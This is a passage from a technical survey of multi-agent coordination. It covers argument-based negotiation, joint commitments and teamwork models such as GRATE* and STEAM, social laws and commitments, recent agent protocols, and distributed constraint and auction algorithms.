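Sycara's work led to systems in which the parties argue with each other directly. *Multiagent Compromise via Negotiation* (Sycara, 1989) already allowed both direct negotiation and a mediator. In the design version that Victor described, one agent sends a proposal with reasons. The other may change its goals in response, and accepts if its payoff is high enough. Otherwise it sends a counterproposal, also with reasons.

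The agents need some shared vocabulary to argue with one another. A marketing agent may not know what "swirl coefficient" means, but it understands "blade efficiency". The structural agent can therefore argue that a shorter blade is more reliable, which makes it safer and so easier to sell, and the aerodynamics agent can argue that a longer one saves fuel, which also helps sales.

In 1998, Kraus, Sycara and Amir Evenchik put such arguments into formal logic and built a general negotiating agent on it. Their agents had no central mechanism to coordinate them and did not have to cooperate. The three tried the approach in the blocks world, where agents needed each other's help to reach their goals. Four of their six types of argument came from the 1985 list: threats, and appeals to self-interest, prevailing practice and counterexamples. The other two were promises of future rewards and appeals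 to past promises, which make more sense between parties that will meet again than from a mediator. This work followed directly from PERSUADER, which Sycara had also worked on.

### Arguments among language-model agents

*ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses formal arguments to settle conflicts among language-model agents that write software requirements. Each of its five agents defends one concern, such as safety, efficiency or energy use. *ArgRE* resembles the work of Kraus and Sycara but does not cite it. It takes its logic from Phan Minh Dung, who in 1995 reduced a debate to a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which. An argument stands if nothing attacks it, or if arguments that stand defeat all its attackers.

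In one example, a safety agent and an efficiency agent disagree about how long a self-driving car may take to combine and check its sensor data.

| | Argument | Attacks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety: allow 500 milliseconds for a careful check | | stands |
| 2 | Efficiency: the car plans every 30 milliseconds, so this is too slow | 1 | falls |
| 3 | Safety: do a fast check in 30, and a thorough one in 500 for anomalies | 1, 2 | falls |
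| 4 | Efficiency: the thorough check must not hold up planning | 3 | falls |
| 5 | Safety: run the thorough check in the background, with a fallback | 3, 4 | stands |
| 6 | Efficiency: accepted | 2 | stands |

Arguments 5 and 6 stand because nothing attacks them. Argument 1 also stands, although the safety agent had replaced it, because both of its attackers are defeated. The logic treats a revision as an attack on the earlier version, so revising the revision restores the original. To remove the abandoned demand, Cheng and colleagues' method depends on a later step that merges argument 1 into argument 5 and keeps argument 1 as a record of the original aim.

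ArgRE's main benefit is a record of why each requirement was accepted. Three raters scored the justification for 21 requirements at 4.32 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.07 for a version that merged the agents' views without formal arguments. The comparison favoured ArgRE because the raters saw its argument records but only a list of final requirements from the other version. The raters also agreed only weakly with each other (0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement). Just 41% of the accepted requirements had a complete record.

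With formal arguments, the requirements satisfied 84.7% of the relevant clauses in safety and security standards, compared with 98.2% without them, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Cheng and colleagues attributed most of the gap to stricter acceptance. Formal arguments also increased the average run time from 55 seconds to 140.

In an added round, agents criticised each other's accepted requirements, and some arguments attacked each other with neither able to defeat the other. A cautious rule rejects both arguments and leaves the decision to a person, which lowered the share of clauses satisfied to 78.3%. A bolder rule keeps the argument with the higher priority, which raised the share to 86.2%. In the self-driving car, for example, the fast check conflicted with a limit on power use. Safety ranked above efficiency and efficiency above energy use, so the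 fast check stayed and the power limit was deferred. The designers' ranking settles such a deadlock, much as the policy of DFI's arbitrator did.

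## Commitments, conventions and social laws, 1990–1999

Bidding, bargaining and arbitration all end in an agreement that the agents still have to carry out. Circumstances may change before they do, and an agent may find that it cannot do its part or that its part no longer serves a purpose. In the 1990s, researchers worked out what such an agent should do and what it should tell the others.

### Jennings's hypothesis

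Jennings proposed in 1993 that every coordination mechanism reduces to commitments and conventions. A convention here consists of a list of reasons for reconsidering a commitment and a list of actions to take when one of them applies. One sample, for agents that can send few messages, works as follows:

1. An agent drops a commitment when it has fulfilled it, when it can no longer fulfil it, or when the reason for it has gone.
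2. If it has fulfilled the commitment, it tells every agent whose work depends on it in any way.
3. If it has not, it tells the agents that cannot do their own work without it.
4. It tells agents that would merely have benefited only if the channel has capacity to spare.

Suppose the western controller in a telephone network has promised to free a circuit at three o'clock. The eastern controller needs the circuit for a hospital, while a third controller wants it only to ease its load. At two o'clock the western controller's emergency line fails, so it has to keep the circuit. It must warn the eastern controller at once, which leaves an hour to arrange something else. It warns the third controller only if the communication channel is not busy.

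Reconsidering a commitment takes time that an agent could spend working. Jennings reported experiments by Kinny and Georgeff (1991) in which agents that never reconsidered their plans did better than those that readily reconsidered them. Jennings still thought elaborate conventions pay off where conditions change quickly.

To support the hypothesis, Jennings restated three existing schemes in terms of commitments and conventions: fixed roles, partial global planning and detailed joint plans. The contract net and the postmen's bargaining can be described in the same way.

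| Scheme | What an agent commits to | Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Contract net | The task it has won | The manager announces the task again if the contractor fails |
| Fixed roles | A type of work, for a long time | The group reorganises when its structure no longer suits the work |
| Partial global planning | Its next goals, their order and timing | Agents report only significant changes |
| Detailed joint plan | Every action in the plan | Agents replan when the situation has changed too much |
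| Postmen's bargaining | Its share of the letters | None, because deals bind absolutely |

RAND's aircraft fit the hypothesis less well. Jennings described them as sending their intentions to a coordinator that planned everyone's actions, but under the policies RAND measured, the chosen aircraft changed only its own route. The "least committed" rule still supports the hypothesis, because it treated an announced route much like a commitment.

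The hypothesis is hard to refute, because Jennings allowed both lists in a convention to be empty, so almost any agreement counts as a commitment with a convention attached. His definition of coordination also excludes some possible counterexamples, since it requires agents to reason about each other's expected actions. The three copies of the Hearsay-II speech program reached the same result as a single copy with all the data, but they made no commitments to each other and had no expectations about each other's actions, so under this definition they were not coordinating. The hypothesis is probably more useful as a checklist for designers, who have to decide when an agent may withdraw from a commitment and whom it must tell. Jennings nevertheless repeated the claim for all DAI systems in a chapter published in 1996.

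### A convoy of two

Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, used a convoy of two drivers to show why a team needs more than matching intentions. Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, contrasted drivers in a convoy with drivers in ordinary traffic, who coordinate through signs and rules but are not a team.

Driver A leads driver B until B recognises the way home. Both intend this, and each knows that the other does, but neither has promised to report anything. The convoy can then fail in several ways:

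- A realises that it doesn't know where B lives. The goal is impossible, so A drops it and speeds off, leaving B puzzled.
- B recognises the way. The goal is achieved, so B pulls over to enjoy the scenery, whatever A may make of it.
- B has engine trouble and pulls over. A concludes that B now knows the way, and drives on.
- A makes a turn. B concludes that A is lost, and makes other plans.

In the last two cases nobody has abandoned the goal. The convoy fails because each driver knows that the other could abandon it silently.

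Levesque and colleagues started from a single agent's commitment. An agent has a persistent goal if it believes the goal is not yet achieved, wants to achieve it, and keeps wanting to until it believes the goal is achieved, impossible or pointless. A goal becomes pointless when the agent's reason for it disappears.

Replacing belief with mutual belief is not enough to extend the definition to two agents. Mutual belief means that both believe something, both believe that the other believes it, and so on without end. Under the extended definition, the pair would keep the goal until they mutually believed that it was achieved, impossible or pointless. But if A alone learns that the goal is impossible, A has to drop it before they mutually believe this, so the shared goal ends earlier than the definition allows.

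The final definition leaves room for private discoveries. Two agents have a joint persistent goal under these conditions:

1. They mutually believe that the goal is not yet achieved.
2. They mutually believe that both want to achieve it.
3. Until they mutually believe that the goal is achieved, impossible or pointless, they mutually believe that each holds it as at least a "weak goal".

An agent with a weak goal either still wants to achieve the goal, or has learned that the goal is achieved or impossible and wants the other agent to know. In the convoy, B must therefore signal when it recognises the way, and A must signal if it gets lost. If B pulls over without a signal, A assumes that B still needs a guide.

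An agent therefore must not give up merely because it suspects that its partner has. It may waste some effort, but it can count on the partner to tell it if the goal is hopeless. Levesque and colleagues compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, because if both agents quit at the first doubt, the project fails for both. The definition also explains why contracts usually require a concrete deliverable, since a party must show the other that it has done its part. But it offers no way to create trust. If one party distrusts the other's aims, they have no mutual belief and so no joint commitment.

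Jennings cited a 1984 result by Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses that agents cannot attain mutual belief if messages may get lost or take an uncertain time to arrive. If A signals to B, A needs to know that B received the signal, so B acknowledges it. B then needs to know that the acknowledgement arrived, and so on without end. Levesque and colleagues assumed that agents can always reach the right mutual belief. *Joint Behavior and Common Belief* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2023) gives an example of joint behaviour without common belief, which is another name for mutual belief. It shows that a weaker variant, action-stamped common belief, is in a sense both necessary and sufficient for joint behaviour. Roughly, each agent needs the belief when it takes its own action, and the agents need not all acquire it at the same moment.

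### Fault-finding in an electricity network

Jennings (1992), in *Joint Intentions as a Model of Multi-Agent Cooperation in Complex Dynamic Environments*, described what happened when agents lacked such a duty to report. GRATE, a system based on a real application in northern Spain, dealt with faults in an electricity network. When something unexpected happened, some agents kept working on goals that another agent knew to be obsolete. Others dropped tasks without telling the agent that had requested them, or waited for results that no agent was producing.

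Its successor, GRATE*, used a model that Jennings called joint responsibility, in which agents commit to a shared plan as well as a shared goal. Agents drop the plan if it will not work, if they cannot carry it out, or if one of them has not done its part properly. They then look for a new plan, with a different team if necessary, and abandon the goal only if they find none.

Three agents handled faults. The monitoring agent received messages from the network and decided whether they indicated a fault. The diagnosis agent produced a quick, approximate list of faulty parts and then a more accurate one. The blackout agent worked out which area had lost power. The diagnosis agent used this as a check, because the faulty parts had to lie inside that area. Meanwhile the monitoring agent kept watching, since the fault might be temporary or a new one might invalidate the diagnosis.

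The agent that detected the need for joint action led it. It asked the others whether they would take part, then agreed on a time for each action with the agent that would perform it. If an action clashed with an agent's existing commitments, the higher-priority task kept its time. In one of Jennings's examples, the blackout agent already has two tasks planned when the leader's request arrives.

| Task | Priority | Old time | New time |
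|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the blackout area (new request) | 7 | none | 20–35 |
| Check assumptions about restoring power | 6 | 19–29 | 36–46 |
| Update the network model | 3 | 38–44 | 47–53 |

The new task displaces the second, which then displaces the third. The agent settles the whole conflict by itself and only has to tell the leader that it accepts the time.

*Using joint responsibility to coordinate collaborative problem solving in dynamic environments* (Jennings and Mamdani, 1999; first presented in 1992) compared three kinds of group on this task in simulation. The "responsible" group followed the full model. "Selfish" agents formed teams and plans in the same way, but an agent that found that the joint action would fail stopped work without telling the others. "Implicit" groups formed no teams, and each agent planned for itself and sent the others information it expected them to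 find useful.

Jennings and Mamdani made joint actions fail at random times, for reasons spread evenly over the conditions in the model. They measured wasted effort as the number of processing cycles between when a reason to stop arose and when an agent stopped, averaged over three agents and 100 runs. The responsible group wasted significantly less effort than the other two, and the selfish group wasted the most. They published these results as curves without stating the averages.

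The selfish group also lacked the informal exchange of information that the implicit group had, so its result shows what happens when agents get no warning. Comparing the responsible and implicit groups better shows what an explicit duty to report adds. The measure also leaves out the considerable time needed to organise a team. The leader allowed two messages for each action assigned to another agent, some processing time for every action, and one final message. With four actions, two of them by other agents, the lead time is 5d + 4s, where d is the time to deliver a message and s the time to process one. If s is 1, the lead time rises from 9 units when d is 1 to 54 when d is 10. In the trials, the responsible group's start and finish times rose more sharply with message delay than the implicit group's, and Jennings and Mamdani suggested a lighter protocol for urgent work.

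### Helicopter teams

Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997) applied joint persistent goals to larger teams with a system called STEAM. Tambe's agents flew simulated attack helicopters in military training exercises. In 1995 and 1996 they had relied on coordination rules written for particular situations, which failed in unanticipated ways. In one run, a scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of its company waited indefinitely for its report. In another, a commander ended an engagement and flew home, leaving its company at the battle position.

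In STEAM, agents start a team task by exchanging requests and confirmations, after which they have the reporting duty of a joint persistent goal. They divide the task into smaller ones and form a joint commitment for each, sometimes within a subteam. STEAM also records which roles a task needs. If the only scout crashes, the others infer that scouting is now impossible and return to base. If the orders failed to name a scout, another subteam can take on the role.

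Telling everyone everything takes too much communication in a large team, so an agent sends a message if the probability that its teammates lack the information, multiplied by the cost of the resulting confusion, exceeds the cost of the message. Suppose confusion would cost 50 and a message costs 4. In clear weather, an agent may estimate a 5% chance that the others missed a landmark, for an expected cost of 2.5, and stay silent. In fog, it may estimate a 50% chance, for an expected cost of 25, and report the landmark.

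Tambe tested this rule with four helicopters under six conditions, including poor visibility and higher communication costs. The "balanced" team used the rule and completed its mission in all six. A "cautious" team that reported everything also succeeded, but sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. A "reckless" team that communicated only when the stakes were highest got stuck on the way to the battle position even under normal conditions. In a separate exercise with transport helicopters, the reckless team succeeded with one or two messages, but failed when the transports arrived late at the meeting point. With more than six or seven helicopters, the cautious team sent so many messages that the simulation could no longer run in real time on the computer available.

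STEAM's teamwork rules were also reusable. Tambe wrote 283 of them for the attack helicopters and reused them all unchanged for the transport helicopters. A simulated football team used only 110, or 38%, partly because its players could not reliably recognise when a teammate had failed. Without STEAM, the attack helicopters' 17 team tasks would have needed at least 51 special communication rules, since each task required a request, a confirmation and a notice of termination. These figures support a general model of teamwork more strongly than the favourable reviews expert pilots gave the teams after about ten exercises, because those reviews involved no comparison.

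STEAM builds directly on the work of Levesque and colleagues, and Tambe compared it at length with GRATE*. Its agents also share one designer and one goal. An agent with a different owner might report that a goal had become impossible just to get out of pursuing it.

### Leaving by payment

An agent that works for its own owner may want to leave a contract because it has received a better offer, but a better offer does not end a joint persistent goal. Tuomas Sandholm and Lesser proposed levelled commitment for such agents in 1995. Each contract specifies a penalty for each party, and either party can leave at any time by paying its own penalty. The size of the penalty determines the level of commitment.

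Suppose a contract is worth 3 to agent A, and A then receives a rival offer worth 8. The penalty for leaving is 4, so A gets 8 − 4 = 4 if it leaves and 3 if it stays. Its partner B receives the penalty and has to replace A, so B gains if the replacement costs less than 4. If it costs 1, B gains 3. Under a fully binding contract, A would have stayed and both agents would have missed these gains.

The penalty can be too high or too low. If it were 6, A would get only 2 by leaving, so it would stay, although leaving would raise its earnings by 5 before the penalty and cost B only 1. If the penalty were 1, A would leave for an offer of 5 even if replacing A cost B 3. A would gain 1 and B would lose 2.

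Each agent may also wait for the other to withdraw first. Suppose B has a rival offer worth 8 too. A gets 8 − 4 = 4 if it leaves first, but 8 + 4 = 12 if B does. B faces the same choice, so both may hold out, and if neither leaves, each gets 3. Sandholm and Lesser showed that levelled commitment can still raise every party's expected payoff, and that it makes some deals possible that agents would refuse if they could never withdraw.

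Nobody has to judge whether an agent's reason for leaving is genuine, but the scheme still depends on an institution, such as a court or a bank that holds deposits, to make the agent pay.

### Traffic laws for robots

Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed in 1992 that designers settle many conflicts before the agents start. A social law forbids certain actions in certain situations, and everyone who writes a program for the system agrees to obey it. Their main example was mobile robots on a grid.

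In the simplest law, all the robots move one square at every step along a single loop. They go left along even rows and right along odd ones, moving down a row at each end, and return to the top along the rightmost column, which is reserved for this. Since they all advance at the same time, no two can collide, and they need neither messages nor sensors to avoid one another.

Following the loop makes the robots' journeys longer. The loop passes through every square, so on a 4 by 4 grid a robot needs 15 steps to reach the square directly behind it. On a 100 by 100 grid, the longest journey takes 9,999 steps, compared with at most 198 by a direct route. Shoham and Tennenholtz also designed more elaborate laws that keep journeys much closer to the direct route when there are few robots relative to the size of the grid.

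A useful law must forbid enough to prevent conflicts but leave every agent a way to reach its goals. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding such a law is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case, though some restricted cases are easier. The designer does this work only once, before the system runs, whereas agents that negotiate must do more work for every conflict. But a law covers only what its designers foresaw. A robot that breaks down on the loop blocks every robot behind it unless the law provides for breakdowns.

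### Commitments that others can check

Joint persistent goals depend on the agents' internal beliefs and goals, which an outsider cannot inspect. In the 1990s, Cristiano Castelfranchi and Munindar Singh developed an account of commitment as a public relation between agents. In his essay *Commitments for MAS*, Singh recalls nearly two decades of discussion with Castelfranchi.

In a social commitment, a debtor owes something to a creditor. Castelfranchi added a witness and argued that the creditor acquires rights, such as the right to check on the debtor and to protest if it does not deliver. In Singh's account, the debtor may discharge the commitment by doing what it promised, cancel it, or delegate it to another debtor. The creditor may release the debtor or assign the claim to another creditor.

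Suppose the eastern controller promises to free a circuit if the western controller first gives up its place at a shared switch. The promise is conditional until the western controller gives up its place, and then the eastern controller is obliged to free the circuit. A third party that has seen the messages and the state of the switch can tell whether the eastern controller has kept its promise, without knowing what either program believes. Singh objected in 1998 that such a check is impossible when messages are defined by the sender's beliefs and intentions, as FIPA defined them.

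Social commitments can also replace fixed sequences of messages. Pınar Yolum and Singh showed this in 2002 with NetBill, a protocol for buying digital goods. In the original protocol, the customer must ask for a price before the merchant quotes one, and must accept the quote before the merchant sends the goods. In the version based on commitments, the merchant can make an unrequested offer or send the goods before the customer accepts. Any order is acceptable as long as no commitment is left unfulfilled at the end.

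The two parties can still disagree about what is owed. If the western controller's message about the switch gets lost, the western controller will conclude that the eastern controller owes it a circuit, while the eastern controller will know of no such commitment. A public record also does not compel agents to keep their commitments. In 1993 Jennings had listed how to make agents honour their commitments as an open question, and social commitments answer only the part about detecting a breach.

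### What each scheme asks of the agents

| | Private mental states | Cost of monitoring | When circumstances change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint persistent goal | Requires mutual belief about goals | Every member watches the goal and reports to the others | Members stop once all know that the goal is achieved, impossible or pointless |
| Levelled commitment | Irrelevant to the contract, though agents may guess whether the other will leave | Somebody collects the penalty | An agent leaves if this is worth the penalty |
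| Social law | Irrelevant | None if all obey, otherwise somebody has to catch offenders | The law stays the same until designers change it |
| Social commitment | Irrelevant | Somebody records messages and actions | The debtor cancels or the creditor releases it, and others can see which |

Joint persistent goals prevent the most wasted work when conditions change, but only among agents that can believe each other's reports. Social laws take the least effort to run where conflicts are frequent and alike, as on the robots' grid. Levelled commitments and social commitments suit agents with separate owners. The two can be used together, with the public record showing who left and the contract setting the penalty for leaving.

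### Agent protocols and norms since 2025

The Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced in April 2025 for agents from different companies, lets one agent give another a task with a status such as working, completed, failed or cancelled. The status gives the first agent much of the information that a joint persistent goal obliges a partner to report, but the protocol does not represent the task as a commitment with a debtor and a creditor.

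Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, comes closer to a social commitment. A shopper signs a digital mandate specifying what an agent may buy, and the merchant and the payment company can check the signature instead of trusting the agent's account of what the shopper wanted. This is useful because agents built on language models do not always keep their promises. The mandate serves a similar purpose to Singh's public record, but Google based it on digital credentials, a technology developed for proving identity and other claims online.

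In 2025, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied whether language-model agents can develop conventions without a designer. In each round, two agents from a group each chose a name from a list and scored if they chose the same one. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds, but each group still settled on a single name. A large enough minority that always used a different name could then make the whole group switch to it.

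## Constraint and auction algorithms, 1992 to the present

Commitments define what agents owe one another, but a group first has to find compatible commitments. From 1992, part of the field treated this search as a mathematical problem. In *Distributed Constraint Satisfaction for Formalizing Distributed Problem Solving*, Yokoo, Durfee and colleagues (1992) modeled cooperation as a problem in which each agent controls a variable and picks its value from a finite list. Constraints specify which combinations of values are allowed. Two agents are in conflict when their values break a constraint, and the group has solved the problem when its values satisfy every constraint.

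Distributed constraint satisfaction covers much of the earlier work, including multistage negotiation and distributed truth maintenance, where each shared belief is a variable with the values "believed" and "not believed". Yokoo and Hirayama also mention a hospital timetable for ten departments of twenty nurses each. The departments were nearly independent but had to agree on nurses' transport.

The agents could send all their variables and constraints to one leader to solve. Yokoo and colleagues objected that an agent may store a constraint as a complicated internal function and would have to convert it into something like a table of allowed combinations before sending it. If each agent is the secretary of a different person, those people may also not want one program to have everyone's information.

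### Three agents and two values

The asynchronous backtracking algorithm lets all the agents work at the same time. It ranks them in a fixed order, such as alphabetically by name. When two agents share a constraint, the higher-ranking one reports its value to the other, which has to adapt.

Suppose agents x1 and x3 may each take the value 1 or 2, while x2 may take only 2. x3 must differ from both x1 and x2. The agents rank in the order x1, x2, x3, and x1 starts with 1.

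1. x1 reports to x3 that its value is 1, and x2 reports that its value is 2.
2. x3 has no value left, because x1 has taken 1 and x2 has taken 2. It records the combination "x1 = 1 and x2 = 2" as a nogood, meaning a set of values that cannot be part of any solution. It sends the nogood to x2, the lowest-ranking agent named in it. In the meantime it disregards x2 and takes the value 2, which at least differs from x1's.
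3. x2 cannot change, since 2 is its only value. The nogood names x1, with which x2 had no constraint until now, so x2 asks x1 to report its value to it in future. x2 also works out that "x1 = 1" is a nogood by itself, and sends this to x1. It confirms to x3 that its own value is still 2.
4. x1 rules out 1, changes to 2 and reports this to x2 and x3.
5. x3 now knows that both of the others have 2, so it takes 1. Nobody has a reason to object, and the messages stop.

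x1 never learns why 1 was impossible. It has no constraint with x2 and knows nothing about x2's list of values. Messages may also arrive late, so a nogood always names the values that caused the trouble. If x1 had already changed to 2 for some other reason, it would see that the nogood no longer applied and ignore it.

### Why the exchange always ends

Agents could go on changing their values forever if a change by x1 made x2 change, which made x3 change, which made x1 change again. The ranking prevents this because an agent changes its value only in response to agents ranked above it or to a proof that one of its values cannot work.

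Yokoo and colleagues proved that the exchange ends, beginning with the highest-ranking agent. This agent receives only nogoods. Its list of values is finite, so it either reaches a value to which nobody objects and keeps it, or runs out. Once it has settled, the same reasoning applies to each lower-ranking agent in turn. If the highest-ranking agent runs out of values, the problem has no solution. In the example, this would happen if x1 could take only the value 1. The nogood "x1 = 1" would leave it with no values, and it would tell the others to stop.

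The proof assumes that every message arrives eventually and that messages from one agent to another arrive in the order they were sent. It sets no useful limit on running time, because in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the number of variables. Agents that have found a solution stop sending messages, so they need a separate routine to detect that all of them have finished.

### What a fixed order costs

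When an agent makes a bad choice, the agents ranked below it have to prove that the choice is bad before that agent will change it. With three agents this takes two nogoods, but with a hundred it can mean trying a huge number of combinations. A better order would have avoided this in the example. If x2, which has only one possible value, had ranked first and x3 second, x2 would have taken 2, x3 would have taken 1 and x1 would have taken 2, with no objections. But the best order may not be known in advance.

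*Asynchronous Weak-commitment Search for Solving Distributed Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Yokoo, 1995) lets agents change their priority order during the search. Each agent has a priority number that starts at 0, and names break ties. An agent that has no consistent value left sends a nogood, raises its number to one more than the highest among the agents it shares constraints with, and takes the value that breaks the fewest constraints. Those agents must then adapt to it because it now has higher priority.

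In the example, x3 raises its priority to 1. Each of its values breaks one constraint, so suppose it picks the value 1. x1 now ranks below x3 and has an alternative, so it changes to 2 and the problem is solved. If x3 picks 2 instead, x2 has no alternative, so it raises its own priority to 2 and keeps its value. x3 then has to change to 1, and x1 changes to 2 as before. In both cases the agent that has an alternative ends up changing its value. RAND's least constrained policy for aircraft had the same effect, though the aircraft had to exchange scores first.

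Yokoo compared the two algorithms in simulation. In each cycle, every agent reads its messages, computes once and sends its replies. He stopped any run that reached 1,000 cycles and counted it as 1,000. He used three problems. In the queens problem, each agent places one queen in its own row of a chessboard so that no queen attacks another. In the colouring problem, each agent chooses one of three colours, which must differ from its neighbours' colours. The third problem used data from the backbone network of the Japanese telephone company NTT, with ten requests for circuits and fifty possible routes for each.

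| | Fixed order: solved | Fixed order: average cycles | Changing order: solved | Changing order: average cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 queens | 100% | 105.4 | 100% | 41.5 |
| 100 queens | 14% | 931.4 | 100% | 50.8 |
| Colouring, 60 agents | 13% | 917.4 | 100% | 59.4 |
| NTT circuits | 32% | 984.8 | 100% | 17.3 |

The changing order was 2.5 times as fast as the fixed one with ten queens and 57 times as fast on NTT's circuits. The true gap in the last three rows is larger, because the limit cut off the slow runs. Some of the gain came from the rule of breaking the fewest constraints, which the fixed-order version in the table did not use. With that rule added, Yokoo's fixed-order version solved 63% of the NTT problems in an average of 428.4 cycles, so changing the order still made a 25-fold difference there.

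Yokoo read the ranking as a hierarchy of authority, and concluded that a flexible organisation performs better than a rigid one. That seems a bit too strong, because the experiments compared a changing order with an arbitrary alphabetical one, and not with one that put the most constrained agents first. They do show that a group does badly when an agent that was ranked high arbitrarily makes an early mistake. Measuring performance in cycles also leaves out message overhead, which matters more for a radio network than for a simulation.

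Agents using the changing order must remember every nogood to be certain of finding a solution, and the number of nogoods can grow exponentially. Yokoo found that agents keeping only the ten most recent nogoods still solved all the test problems.

### When some constraint has to give

If x1 can take only 1, asynchronous backtracking reports that no solution exists, which is little help to agents that have to act anyway. Distributed constraint optimization instead assigns a penalty to each violation, and the agents look for the values with the lowest total. Suppose the penalty is 5 if x1 and x3 are equal and 3 if x2 and x3 are equal. The total is 5 if x3 takes 1 and 3 if it takes 2, so x3 should take 2.

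ADOPT, which Modi, Shen and colleagues (2003), in *An Asynchronous Complete Method for Distributed Constraint Optimization*, introduced, finds the lowest total without gathering the problem in one place. Yokoo and Tambe, whose helicopter teams used joint commitments, were among its designers. The agents first arrange themselves in a tree, in which an agent shares constraints only with those directly above or below it on its own branch. Values travel down the tree and costs travel up. Here x3 can be at the top, with x1 and x2 on separate branches:

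1. x3 tries 1 and reports this to both branches. x1 replies that the cost is 5, and x2 that it is 0.
2. The total for 1 is 5. x3 knows nothing yet about 2, which might cost as little as 0, so it switches to 2.
3. x1 replies that the cost is now 0, and x2 that it is 3. The total for 2 is 3.
4. x3 knows that no value costs less than 3 and has found one that costs exactly 3, so it stops.

In step 2, x3 abandoned its first value because another might be better. Earlier methods waited for proof that it was, which required costs from the entire network and forced agents to work one after another. An ADOPT agent may have to return to a value it gave up too early, so the agent above sends it a threshold, a cost below which it need not search. Users can also accept a total within a set error of the best. With an allowed error of 5, x3 would have stopped in step 1, because a total of 5 is at most 5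 above the best.

On colouring problems with 14 agents and two constraints per agent, ADOPT was about 100 times as fast as the earlier method that guaranteed the best answer. It also solved such problems with 40 agents. Problems with three constraints per agent were much harder, but with 18 agents, allowing an error of 5 cut the time by a factor of 35, to under 200 cycles. The answers were usually better than the guarantee. With an allowed error of 3, ADOPT still found the best solution in 90% of cases and was off by one violated constraint in the rest.

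### Growth in messages

Exact methods need more of some resource, such as time, memory or communication, to guarantee an optimal solution. Fioretto, Pontelli and Yeoh (2016), in *Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems and Applications*, compared how the resource needs of a dozen methods grow. The table omits constant factors and uses n for the number of agents, d for the number of values each can take, m for the largest number of neighbours an agent has, r for the number of rounds, and w for the width of the tree, which measures how entangled the constraints are.

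| | Messages, worst case | Size of the largest message | Always finds the best solution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADOPT | dⁿ | n | Yes |
| DPOP | n | dʷ | Yes |
| Max-sum | r × n × m | d | Only if the constraints form no loops |

ADOPT sends many small messages. With 20 agents and three possible values for each agent, the worst case is 3²⁰ messages, or about 3.5 billion. DPOP, another method that works on a tree, sends only a few messages per agent, but each lists a score for every combination of values that matters to the agents above. *Decentralised Coordination of Low-Power Embedded Devices Using the Max-Sum Algorithm* (Farinelli, Rogers and colleagues, 2008) reports that DPOP's largest message on colouring problems had 2,187 entries with 10 agents and 1,594,323 with 25. The sensors the paper aimed to coordinate had 8 kilobytes of memory, too little for even the smaller message.

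Max-sum instead gives up the guarantee of always finding the best answer. Each agent sends each neighbour a short table that gives, for every value the neighbour might choose, the best result the agents on the sender's side could achieve. In the example, x1's table gives x3 a cost of 5 for choosing 1 and 0 for choosing 2, while x2's table gives it 0 for 1 and 3 for 2. x3 adds the tables, gets 5 for 1 and 3 for 2, and picks 2. This method always finds the best answer if the constraints form no loops. If they do, an agent's own information can come back to it by another route, and it may count the same cost twice or keep changing its choice.

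In the tests, loops kept many runs from settling, including 93% of those with 10 agents on one set of graphs. When Farinelli and colleagues had each agent also take account of conflicts between its neighbours, every run settled, on average within half a violated constraint of the best solution. Max-sum generated less than a hundredth of DPOP's traffic with 25 agents, but at least ten times as much as simpler methods in which agents send only their current value. Its messages repeated enough information that the agents still did well when 90% of the messages were lost.

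Lesser's group partly returned to using a central solver. In a method he and Roger Mailler published in 2004, the highest-ranking agent in a conflict acts as mediator, collects its neighbours' constraints and proposes values for all the neighbours. If two mediators' solutions clash, the mediators take in more of the problem. Fioretto and colleagues recommend this method over the other search methods where memory is scarce and owners accept the loss of privacy. They also note that the original version could fail to find a solution when mediators worked at the same time, which other researchers corrected in 2008.

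### Auctions without an auctioneer

Robot teams mostly face the contract net's question of who does what, and early robot auctions kept its manager. Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, did without one. In their consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), the robots alternate between two phases:

1. Each robot builds a bundle of tasks by itself. It repeatedly adds the task that raises the score of its route the most, provided that its bid for the task beats the highest bid it knows of.
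2. Neighbouring robots compare their lists of the highest bid and the winner for each task. A robot that has been outbid drops the task, along with every task it added afterwards.

An agent that loses a task has to drop the tasks it added later, because its bids on them are now wrong. For example, a drone might bid to photograph a bridge and then, because it will be nearby, bid high to photograph the next village. If it loses the bridge, the village is worth less to it because it no longer has another reason to fly to the area. Sandholm's trucks ran into the same problem when they had several bids outstanding.

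CBBA ends with no task assigned twice and a total score at least half the best possible. The score guarantee is easiest to see when each robot can take only one task. The auction blocks an award in the best allocation only by making another with at least as high a score, and each award it makes can block at most two in the best allocation, one that needs the same robot and one that needs the same task.

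The two-task example from the contract net illustrates this. If each task is worth 10, X scores 8 on task 1 and 7 on task 2 after costs, and Y scores 6 and 1. X wins task 1 and Y is left with task 2, for a total of 9. The best allocation gives task 1 to Y and task 2 to X, for a total of 13. CBBA therefore produces the same poor allocation as the contract net, but the loss is limited. Even if Y scored 0 on task 2, the total would be 8, or 62% of the best.

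The guarantee applies to scores and does not extend to costs. It also requires that taking on one task never make another more valuable to a robot, and Sandholm's pair of deliveries to a remote village breaks this condition. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) encountered the same problem among satellites that divide up observations. The satellites adjust their bids so that the robots' rules still lead to agreement, but running the auction to its normal end took too long to produce a schedule in time.

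Other recent work has tried to reduce the traffic. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes a variant in which robots broadcast only in response to certain events. This cut communication by 52% with equally good allocations. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026) tests a version in which robots send only the entries that have changed and relay information about other robots' bids. A late message that a robot has released a task cannot cancel a stronger claim that another robot has made since.

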